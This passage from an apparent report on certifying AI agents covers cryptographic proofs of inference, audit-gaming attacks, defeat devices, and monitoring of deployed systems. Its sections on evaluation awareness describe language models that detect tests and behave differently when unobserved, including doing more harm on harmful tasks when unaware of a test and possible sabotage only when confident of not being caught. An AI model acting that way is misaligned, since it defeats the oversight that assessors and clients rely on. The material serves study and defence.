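The example is sound but not zero-knowledge, because the client can divide *g*(*t*) by *a*(*t*) and recover both weights. A zero-knowledge system hides the messages behind random numbers. Solberg's system leaves this out, so each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. A company that proved 100 decisions a day would reach that number in less than seven months.

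### What a proof can be about

| Kind of proof | What the verifier learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The committed model gave this answer to this input | Whether the answer is right |
| Evaluation | The committed model got this score on this test | How it does on other inputs |
| Training | This procedure, run on the committed data, produced the model | Whether the data are suitable |
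| Data distribution | The data have the stated make-up | Whether the records are true |

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, build evaluation proofs from inference proofs. The developer proves the model's output for each item in a dataset and packages the results as an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no conversation between the two sides.)

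A client needs an inference proof as well as an evaluation proof. Even after an assessor has accepted an evaluation proof for the model behind *c*, the company could answer the client's requests with a different model. To prevent this, the company must attach an inference proof that refers to the same *c* to each answer.

Duddu and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs for showing the make-up of training data but chose another cryptographic method, secure two-party computation. The prover splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two servers run by different companies. For example, it could split 37 into 81 and 56, which add up to 37 modulo 100. Each server adds up its own parts, and only the combined totals reveal, say, how many records describe women. The servers then train a model on the same parts, so the prover can't show balanced data and train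 on something else.

This method hides the data only if the two servers don't share their parts with each other. It doesn't hide the model, since Duddu and colleagues give the verifier full access to it. The method also takes a lot of computation, so they start with their quick check of the finished model and use the cryptographic method when a prover that failed it appeals.

### What proofs cost now

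Anthropic's FlashProve, an open-source prototype from November 2026, has proved the largest model of any of these systems, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg published Sable the same month. The other two systems in the table concern training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a trained model reaches a stated score on inputs that an auditor chooses, and VeriLoRA proves single steps of fine-tuning. The figures come from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues' review.

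| System | What it proves | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Inference, Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Inference, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | Score of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens | 131 s | One A100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s | One A100 GPU |

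FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are 18.8 MB each. Sable's proof in the table is about 141 MB and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. The zkLLMPoT proof takes less than half a second to verify, but its proving time is the sum of separate measurements for the parts of the model that the system covers, not the time for one complete run.

Proving takes much longer than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. One reason is that the prover must account for every intermediate number, not only the answer. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. Xia and colleagues add that most provers can't use the parts of a GPU that make AI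 fast, because those parts handle short, imprecise numbers.

Training is even harder to prove. A VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it covers, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 1.5 to 3 days. None of the systems Xia and colleagues list proves the full training of a large language model from scratch.

People still cite much older figures. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B and produced a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.4 seconds to check. Solberg's system proves 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, but its proofs are hundreds of times larger and, unlike zkLLM's, are not zero-knowledge.

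The same paper proposes a check that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers and opens only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4 milliseconds. However, the client sees the weights on that path and can miss errors elsewhere.

### The model in the proof is not quite the original

Language models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the same request can give slightly different results on different hardware. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a whole-number version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Many of these differences are harmless. For two newer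 Qwen models, Solberg found that accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original's. But an assessor who tested the original purchasing agent would have to test the whole-number version too, because the proofs refer to that version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to avoid this by leaving the provider's ordinary system unchanged and proving that each operation's result lies within an allowed rounding error. The design also hides the provider's prompts, which the purchasing company would need.

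Clients should also check how much of an answer a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but more loosely. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as complete. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. Solberg is comparing Sable, his own system, with a rival, but he concedes that FlashProve has smaller proofs, hides the weights and has a protocol whose soundness and secrecy have been checked by computer.

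### A proven score of 99% and a true score below 30%

Luck and colleagues showed at USENIX Security 2026 that a dishonest provider can pass an audit with a bad model even if every proof is sound. In their example, an insurer saves money by denying claims. An auditor sends the insurer past claims with the correct decisions. The insurer commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it decides at least 95% of these claims correctly.

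Because the insurer saw the audit claims before it committed to a model, it can construct training data that leads the model to decide those claims correctly and behave differently on everything else. The proof is sound, since the committed model does score above 95% on the audit claims. But it doesn't show how the model would treat future customers, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

Luck and colleagues tested the attack on six public datasets, including data on income, credit and criminal records. They gave the provider an audit set of 1,000 records (500 for the smallest dataset), trained decision trees on the doctored data, and measured accuracy on records the provider had not used. In the most extreme case, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh records from the same source, where random guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%.

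The attack also worked against fairness audits. The models treated men and women almost identically in the audit data but decided almost entirely by sex elsewhere. In another test, where one of the model's two answers stood for denying a claim, the denial rate looked normal in the audit, but the model denied nearly all new claims.

Results for neural networks were weaker, perhaps because it is harder to make a network memorise exact cases. On employment data, a network averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data. Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but a 19-point gap would still matter to anyone relying on the certificate.

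A proof of training is not an effective defence, because the provider trains the model correctly on the doctored data. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much either, because the provider can add copies of the audit records until the averages match. Luck and colleagues prove that the provider can always pass one common statistical test this way.

They then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable:

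- Three accuracy schemes, zkCNN, ezDPS and one for decision trees, are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, as their designers suggest it could.
- Two fairness schemes, Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, let the provider supply the data for the check.
- Confidential-DPproof certifies differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. A provider can weaken this protection by entering the same person's record several times, and needs no audit data to do it.

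One of the three that resisted the attack makes the provider commit to its model before seeing the test. The other two, OATH and FairProof, check the model's decisions about real clients while it is in use.

Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes works as described. South and colleagues' method is not among the nine, but its attestations concern public inputs, so the same objection applies unless the developer committed to the model before it could see those inputs.

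### Commit first, then sample, then prove

The repair is to change the order of the steps:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh samples at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the required score on them.

The provider can still build a model that memorises certain cases, but it no longer knows which cases to choose. After the samples arrive, it can't switch models, because the new one wouldn't match the commitment. Luck and colleagues prove that this procedure is secure with any suitable commitment and proof system. The schemes for decision trees, zkCNN and ezDPS would need little change to use it.

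The provider sees the samples during the audit, so the auditor has to collect new ones for the next model. This is expensive if each sample needs an expert's decision. Luck and colleagues suggest either using cryptography to keep the samples hidden during the audit or continuously checking the decisions the model makes in use.

The repair doesn't cover differential privacy, because the provider has to choose its own training data. One idea is for each person to sign their record with their own key, so that the provider can prove it used no record twice. Luck and colleagues leave the details to future work. For fairness, *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that hides the model, prevents a non-compliant one from passing unnoticed and doesn't need continuous checks on real users. Three of the team also co-wrote the attack paper.

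### How many fresh samples are enough

Even with honest sampling, a model's error rate on the samples can be lower than its true error rate. Let ℓ be the true error rate and *n* the number of samples. Let *Z*ᵢ be 1 if the model gets sample *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let *L* be the measured error rate, which is the average of the *n* values *Z*ᵢ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that *L* differs from ℓ by some margin δ or more.

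Start with the chance that *L* is too high. For any positive number *s*,

Pr(*L* − ℓ ≥ δ) ≤ exp(−*sn*δ) × E[exp(*s*(*Z*₁ − ℓ))] × … × E[exp(*s*(*Z*ₙ − ℓ))],

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x* and E means the average over all possible samples. This follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative can reach *k* times its average at most 1/*k* of the time. Because each *Z*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, each of the *n* averages is at most exp(*s*²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The whole bound is then exp(−*sn*δ + *ns*²/8). It is smallest when *s* = 4δ, which gives exp(−2*n*δ²). The same argument works if *L* is too low, so

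Pr(|*L* − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*δ²).

To keep this chance below α, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln(2/α) / (2δ²).

A margin of 2 percentage points with a 0.1% chance of error requires ln(2,000) / 0.0008 ≈ 9,500 samples. Luck and colleagues use 10,000, which lowers the chance of error to 0.07%. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many samples.

Suppose the insurer's auditor draws 10,000 fresh claims and passes any model that decides at least 93% of them correctly. A model whose true accuracy is 95% or more will almost certainly pass. One whose true accuracy is below 91% has at most a 0.07% chance of passing, so the auditor can certify an accuracy of at least 91%. To certify 95%, the auditor would have to raise the pass mark to 97%, and only a model with a true accuracy of at least 99% would be almost certain to pass. Even with only 100 claims, the forged model, whose true accuracy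 is 30%, would have less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of reaching 93%.

The derivation also shows why the provider has to commit first. The first inequality multiplies *n* separate averages, which is correct only if the samples are independent and ℓ belongs to a model that was fixed before the auditor drew them. If the provider chooses the model afterwards, it can pick one that gets every sample right, and *L* will be zero whatever ℓ is.

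A provider that fails must get new samples for its next model. The auditor still needs to count the attempts, because a 0.1% chance of passing by luck on each attempt adds up to about 2% over 20 attempts.

For fairness, the auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates. If each rate is off by up to δ, the gap can be off by up to 2δ. Luck and colleagues put the chance of a larger error at no more than 4 exp(−2*m*δ²), where *m* is the number of samples from the smaller group. With *m* = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the margin on the gap is 4 points and the chance is at most about 0.13%. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, the auditor has to draw about 100,000 people to get that many samples. Even a margin of a point or two is far too coarse for the 500-euro rule, where failures are rare and need a different calculation.

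### Proofs compared with enclaves

A client that relies on an enclave trusts the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can get physical access to the chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, it trusts mathematical assumptions that researchers have tried to break for years, and the program that checks the proof. That program can contain mistakes. FlashProve gives a computer-checked proof for its protocol but only tests the software that implements it.

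Enclaves add much less overhead. PAL\*M usually added about 11% or less, while FlashProve and Sable multiply the work by 41 to 95. Enclaves are also more mature. Cloud providers already rent them out, whereas FlashProve is a prototype and Sable's developer intends it for auditors of open models.

An enclave, as in Attestable Audits, can also hide the model from the auditor and the test from the provider, so the auditor could in principle reuse the test. In the commit-sample-prove procedure, by contrast, the provider sees the samples. A provider that proves inference also has to read the client's request, because it runs the model itself.

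For the purchasing company's client, the choice depends mainly on who controls the server. If the company rents it from a large cloud provider, an enclave is the cheaper choice. If the company runs its own data centre, a proof may be worth the extra computing for decisions that move a lot of money.

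## Keeping the certificate true of the system in use

Even if an assessor examines version 3 of the purchasing agent carefully and honestly, the certificate can be wrong about the agent that spends the client's money. The agent may behave differently at work than in a test, the company may change it after the test, or the company may show the assessor one system and run another.

### How Volkswagen's cars detected the test

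For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emissions limits in laboratory tests but exceeded them on the road. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used the engine computer's code and leaked documentation to work out how the cars detected that they were being tested.

Regulators tested emissions on rollers, with the car held in place while its wheels turned. The driver followed a published speed profile so any laboratory could repeat the test. One US profile lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. Because the profile was public, Volkswagen could store it in the car.

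The engine computer started in test mode whenever the temperatures and air pressure were within a wide range. For each known test, it stored a profile with upper and lower limits on the distance covered at each moment. Once the car had strayed outside the limits of every profile, the computer switched to road mode. From 2009, the software stored ten profiles instead of seven, and for three of them it also checked the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out those three.

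The errors this design produced were harmless to Volkswagen, because a car that misclassified ordinary driving as a test only ran clean for a while. Failing to detect a real test could have exposed the fraud.

Volkswagen cheated partly to protect the soot filter. Some measures that reduce nitrogen oxides produce more soot, and according to a New York State complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, said the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406.

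Volkswagen's cars had certificates. To get one, a manufacturer had to list every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature, and Volkswagen left this device out. The standard test could not reveal the omission.

Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the US emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

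The problem was wider than one company. The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. The manufacturers mostly argued that legal exemptions covered their software.

Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. The route and traffic vary, so the software has no fixed curve to match. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own tests. Outsiders can also look for hidden software without reading any code. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a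 seven-step method that uses only vehicle tests and tries it on two Mercedes cars.

### Whether language models can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen's check for emissions tests was code that someone had to order and that others could eventually find. A language model could learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, and no line of code would show it. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

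In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how much a transcript looked like a test to a model. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions that programmers had shared. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, for instance whether the request came from someone with a genuine need. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

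The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers beat its predecessors. The figures depend on the material, since all the models were more likely to rate a real conversation as real if a Claude model had taken part in it. The identity of the participating model explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

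The UK AI Security Institute got a much more reassuring result with test sessions that matched real ones more closely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers summarised tasks from logs of the institute's staff using the programming assistant Claude Code, then had the models do the same tasks in a simulation. They showed each model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

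But the same simulation did not disguise tests of sabotage, which gave a model an opportunity to undermine safety research. The models often cited the task's high stakes as their reason for calling it a test. Souly and colleagues conclude that a test's surroundings can be made realistic, but that a suspicious task may still give the test away. Tests of the purchasing agent are easier to disguise, because a request for 900 euros' worth of toner is ordinary and an assessor can copy real requests closely. A crudely forged invoice would make a test easier to spot.

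Tests realistic enough to go undetected by current models may not go undetected by later ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to detect tests increased predictably with model size.

### What silence about testing proves

Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 36.3% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering, and in 17.1% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Training can raise the rate unintentionally. For OpenAI's o3, it rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve capabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

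A low rate of answers that show awareness of a test is weak evidence that a model can't detect the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the numbers that six open models compute while reading a prompt. They recorded how these numbers differ between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an evaluator. That difference also separated real conversations from test questions in every model, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, gives the same warning about its own low figures.

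In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to code more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between the two settings remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

### Whether the difference affects behaviour

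To test whether awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behavior, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the request the same. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, did this by starting the model's reasoning with a statement that this was an evaluation. They gave 17 models harmful requests wrapped in a role-play designed to get around refusals. The inserted statement raised the share of safe responses by 33 percentage points on average. The share rose from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B but hardly changed for a few models.

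An inserted sentence is a much stronger cue than anything in a well-made test, so the experiment shows how much behaviour can change but doesn't measure how much it changes in practice. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used a less visible intervention. They edited the weights of three models to make reasoning about tests more or less frequent, then counted how often the models carried out harmful tasks with realistic details.

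| Model | Unedited | More test awareness | Less test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Qwen3 did twice as much harm when it was less likely to treat the task as a test, which should worry anyone relying on a certificate. The other two models did more harm when they were more likely to treat it as a test, perhaps because a simulated task seems to have no victims. A test would make those two look worse than they are. Editing weights can have side effects, so the figures are better evidence that the direction of the effect varies between models than of its exact size.

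There is good evidence that models can often detect tests and that this awareness can change their behaviour, but little evidence about how much the behaviour of commercial models differs between testing and use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they add that their tests would have missed a model that might sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

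Some cues that could reveal a test to the purchasing agent are easy to remove. Abdelnabi and Salem used obviously fictitious web addresses, such as ones containing ".mock", to prompt reasoning about tests. An assessor who invents suppliers should give them believable names and addresses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one number changed after the analysis

The purchasing company could raise its agent's limit from 500 to 2,000 euros by editing one number after the assessor has left. Boeing made a proportionally similar change to the 737 MAX. Its MCAS program could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal tail, without any command from the pilots. The early design limited each tail movement to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed, and it let a reading from a single sensor trigger the movement.

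Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Certification rules treat a failure of this kind as catastrophic, and require special safeguards, if pilots take 10 seconds or more to counter it. In its existing assessment, Boeing had assumed four seconds or less, which helped to put the failure in a milder category. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in an early simulator trial, and Boeing did not report this to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

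In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation, summarised in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of transparency, and the FAA's weak oversight.

### Changes that need a new assessment

An assessor could require a new assessment after every change. That would have caught the change to MCAS, but it would discourage a company from fixing a fault, because the repaired version would have no certificate.

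The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-based medical devices agree on changes in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with their first application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) points out that this particularly suits devices designed to evolve over time.

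A plan for the purchasing agent might let the company add suppliers and rewrite the haggling instructions, as long as each new version handles 200 test purchase requests without making an unapproved payment above 500 euros. Any change to the approval module or the agent's means of payment would need a new assessment.

The check is weaker if the company runs the 200 requests itself, as it would under the FDA's approach, where the agency reviews the method beforehand and the manufacturer applies it. A company that used the same requests for every update would gradually fit its agent to them, even without meaning to cheat. Like the insurer in Luck and colleagues' attack, it would then score well only on known cases. The assessor should therefore hold the requests and replace them regularly.

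The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

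Suppose a bank replaces the language model in its credit-scoring software with a cheaper one that it had not planned for. The software's purpose is the same, so the Act requires a full new assessment only if the change affects compliance. The bank has to judge whether it does, and may need to test the new version first. Boeing's engineers faced a similar decision and got it wrong. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so a new assessment need not involve an outsider.

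The client in the running example can avoid this uncertainty by listing in its contract the files that the company may edit freely. A change to any other file would end the certificate.

### A different model behind the same name

A company that sells access to a language model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. Customers see only the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect this. The hardest substitution to detect was a cheaper, compressed copy of the advertised model.

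| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% correct on compressed copies, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Usually named the right family, but gave details such as its size correctly less than 5% of the time |
| Compare scores on standard tests | Almost identical: 78.2% and 77.8% for a large Llama model on general knowledge |
| Compare answers word for word, with randomness switched off | No exact matches, because providers' hardware and software differ |
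| Compare many answers statistically | Some success with large models, but not if the provider substituted only 20% of answers |
| Compare the probabilities the model assigns to each token | The strongest signal, if the provider discloses them |

Style classifiers can detect cruder substitutions. Earlier researchers reported about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart and 80% for large and small models of the same family. Asking a model its name is less reliable, because a provider can easily add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Standard tests use public questions, so a provider can recognise them and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only then.

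The statistical method compares a sample of the provider's answers with a sample from a trusted copy. It calculates a distance *D* between the two samples based on how often their answers have the same token in the same position. It then shuffles the answers between the samples 1,000 times to see how large a distance would arise by chance.

The method fails when the provider mixes models because the distance shrinks quickly. If *P* is the genuine model's distribution of answers, *Q* the substitute's and *q* the share of substituted answers, then

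*D*²(*P*, (1 − *q*)*P* + *qQ*) = *q*² *D*²(*P*, *Q*).

At *q* = 0.2, the squared distance is only 4% of its full value. An auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the difference, and Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance at this value of *q*. Honest providers can also fail the test if their software differs from the auditor's.

Token probabilities depend closely on the weights, so they can reveal even compression of the model. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model, which rules out most closed models, and four of the eleven providers in the study disclosed no probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined provider, and recommended enclaves. In their test, an enclave reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3%. However, they wrote before the TEE.fail attack, which a provider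 that owns its servers could carry out.

Later work covers more ways to cheat. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from 10 families and tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, and which model that is. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) deals with a provider that runs the right model but gives it less reasoning time than the customer paid for.

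The purchasing company's client can't use most of these methods, because it has no copy of the agent to compare with. An assessor that kept the certified version could send the same requests to that version and the agent in use. The client would then learn whether the answers differed without seeing the prompts.

### What ties a certificate to a system

Several measures can connect the certificate to the agent at work, and they catch different failures.

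| Measure | Behaves differently under test | Changes after assessment | Another system runs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version hash, read from the running system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reproducible build | Only if the assessor finds the cause in the source code | Yes, together with a hash check | Yes, together with a hash check |
| Unannounced test | Yes, if it resembles ordinary use | If the change affects the tested behaviour | If enough requests go to the other system |
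| Monitoring in use | If it leads to a visible violation | If it leads to a visible violation | If it leads to a visible violation |
| Expiry | No | Limits how long it matters | No |

**Version hashes.** The certificate should list a hash for everything that affects the agent's behaviour: the weights, prompts, settings, approval module and tools. A hash of the model alone is not enough, because a test result holds only for the combination of model and surrounding software. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same surrounding software raised one model's test score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. If the company rents its model from a developer, it may not have the weights to hash and would then have to rely on the developer's version name.

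A person or a device also has to read the hash from the system in use, as a casino inspector does on the gambling floor and a chip can do on a server. Even then, a match doesn't show that the system behaves in use as it did when tested. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software on the test rollers and on the road, but the software turned on full emissions controls only when it detected a test.

A reproducible build would have let Huawei's inspectors link the code they read to the equipment in the networks. Programmers make a build reproducible by fixing the versions of the compiler and libraries, replacing the current date with a constant, and processing files in a set order. Two laboratories can then compile the code separately and check that their outputs have the same hash.

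With such a link, an assessor who reads the source knows that the same logic runs in the product, but may still miss a cheat. Volkswagen's documentation called its test detector an "acoustic condition", which sounds like a way to make the engine quieter. The method also works only for ordinary code. Rebuilding a large model's weights would mean repeating the training, which would be very expensive and would produce slightly different weights. The assessor therefore has to hash the finished weights, and reading them would not reveal a rule such as "behave well in tests".

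**Unannounced tests.** Test requests hidden among real ones can reveal whether the agent behaves differently outside the announced test, as road tests did for diesel cars. If the agent obeys the limit in the announced test but breaks it in a hidden one, the client knows something is wrong but may not learn which of the three failures caused it.

Comparing a system's behavior in tests with its behavior in use matters more than either result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone can't reveal a gap between the two, because two systems with identical scores can behave differently in use. It recommends limiting what a certificate claims when nobody has measured the gap.

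The client's bank could monitor the agent in use by matching each payment above 500 euros with a recorded approval every month. Because the bank checks every such payment, the agent can't behave differently just for the check. But unless the bank checks before it pays, it will find an unapproved payment only after the money has gone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for continuing to assess models after release, because some behaviour appears only in situations that training and testing did not include.

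Assessors' certificates under the AI Act last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. But the purchasing company can rewrite its prompt within hours, so a certificate with only an end date could stay in force for years after the tested version had been replaced. The client would do better with a certificate that ends on a fixed date or as soon as a listed hash changes, whichever comes first. Changes the assessor has approved in advance would not end it.

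## Certificates for AI agents: standards, tests and what they can show

A certificate that ends as soon as a listed hash changes applies only to the version the assessor examined, but the client still has to find out what the assessor established about it. Several organisations now certify AI agents, or the companies that run them, and the evidence they accept ranges from a written policy to thousands of simulated attacks.

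### AIUC-1: an audit plus quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard made specifically for AI agents. It belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies agents and also insures them. In July 2026 the firm sent the current text to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. The text contains 51 requirements in six areas:

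| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data the agent can reach |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from misusing its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves changes to the system |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks |

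Most of the requirements call for a policy, a safeguard or a record, and an outside auditor checks the evidence that they are met. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from BSI, a British certification body that does such audits, describes them as assessments of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent, provoke harmful answers, draw it into subjects outside its purpose, make it invent facts and get it to misuse its tools. They also test for any other risks the company has listed for its agent. AIUC runs these tests itself, reviews the auditor's findings and issues the certificate.

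The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC first looks for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and helps the company close them. It then tests the agent, and the auditor carries out the full audit. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm with a stake in the scheme. Schellman announced in February that it had become the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor (Schellman, 2026).

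This arrangement gives AIUC several roles that other schemes keep separate. Under the EU's cybersecurity scheme, one organisation tests the product and another decides whether to certify it. AIUC spends weeks helping a company to qualify, and also runs the tests and signs the certificate, though it may divide this work among its staff.

The requirement closest to the 500-euro rule concerns unauthorised actions that an agent takes through its tools. AIUC gives a similar example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the rate or size of transactions, and a record of each tool use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. But AIUC treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, which a company can leave out. The purchasing company could therefore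 probably earn the certificate with a cap of 5,000 euros per payment and no approval step.

The client can close this gap by using the list of risks that the standard requires every company to write, so it needs to see that list as well as the certificate. If the purchasing company lists "a payment above 500 euros without recorded approval", the quarterly tests should cover that risk. The client should also ask which optional requirements the company chose, because these include ongoing monitoring of the listed risks and a way for people to step in while the agent is working.

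The July release also covers agents that write code. One requirement is that the company should detect passwords and access keys when users paste them into a prompt, and keep such credentials out of the code the agent produces. Another concerns the security of the code itself. For example, the company should have safeguards that check whether a software package the agent suggests exists, since an attacker could register a name the agent invented and fill the package with malicious code.

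Some of AIUC's example safeguards are much stronger than others. A scanner that blocks any file containing a recognisable key works however the model behaves, whereas a prompt instruction only makes a leak less likely. None of the six quarterly tests is specifically about generated code, so a client buying a coding agent should ask the company to add insecure code to its list of risks.

### Who pays and what outsiders can see

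The company that wants the certificate is the customer of both AIUC and the auditor. It also chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. The audit firms that promote the standard on their websites have the same interest.

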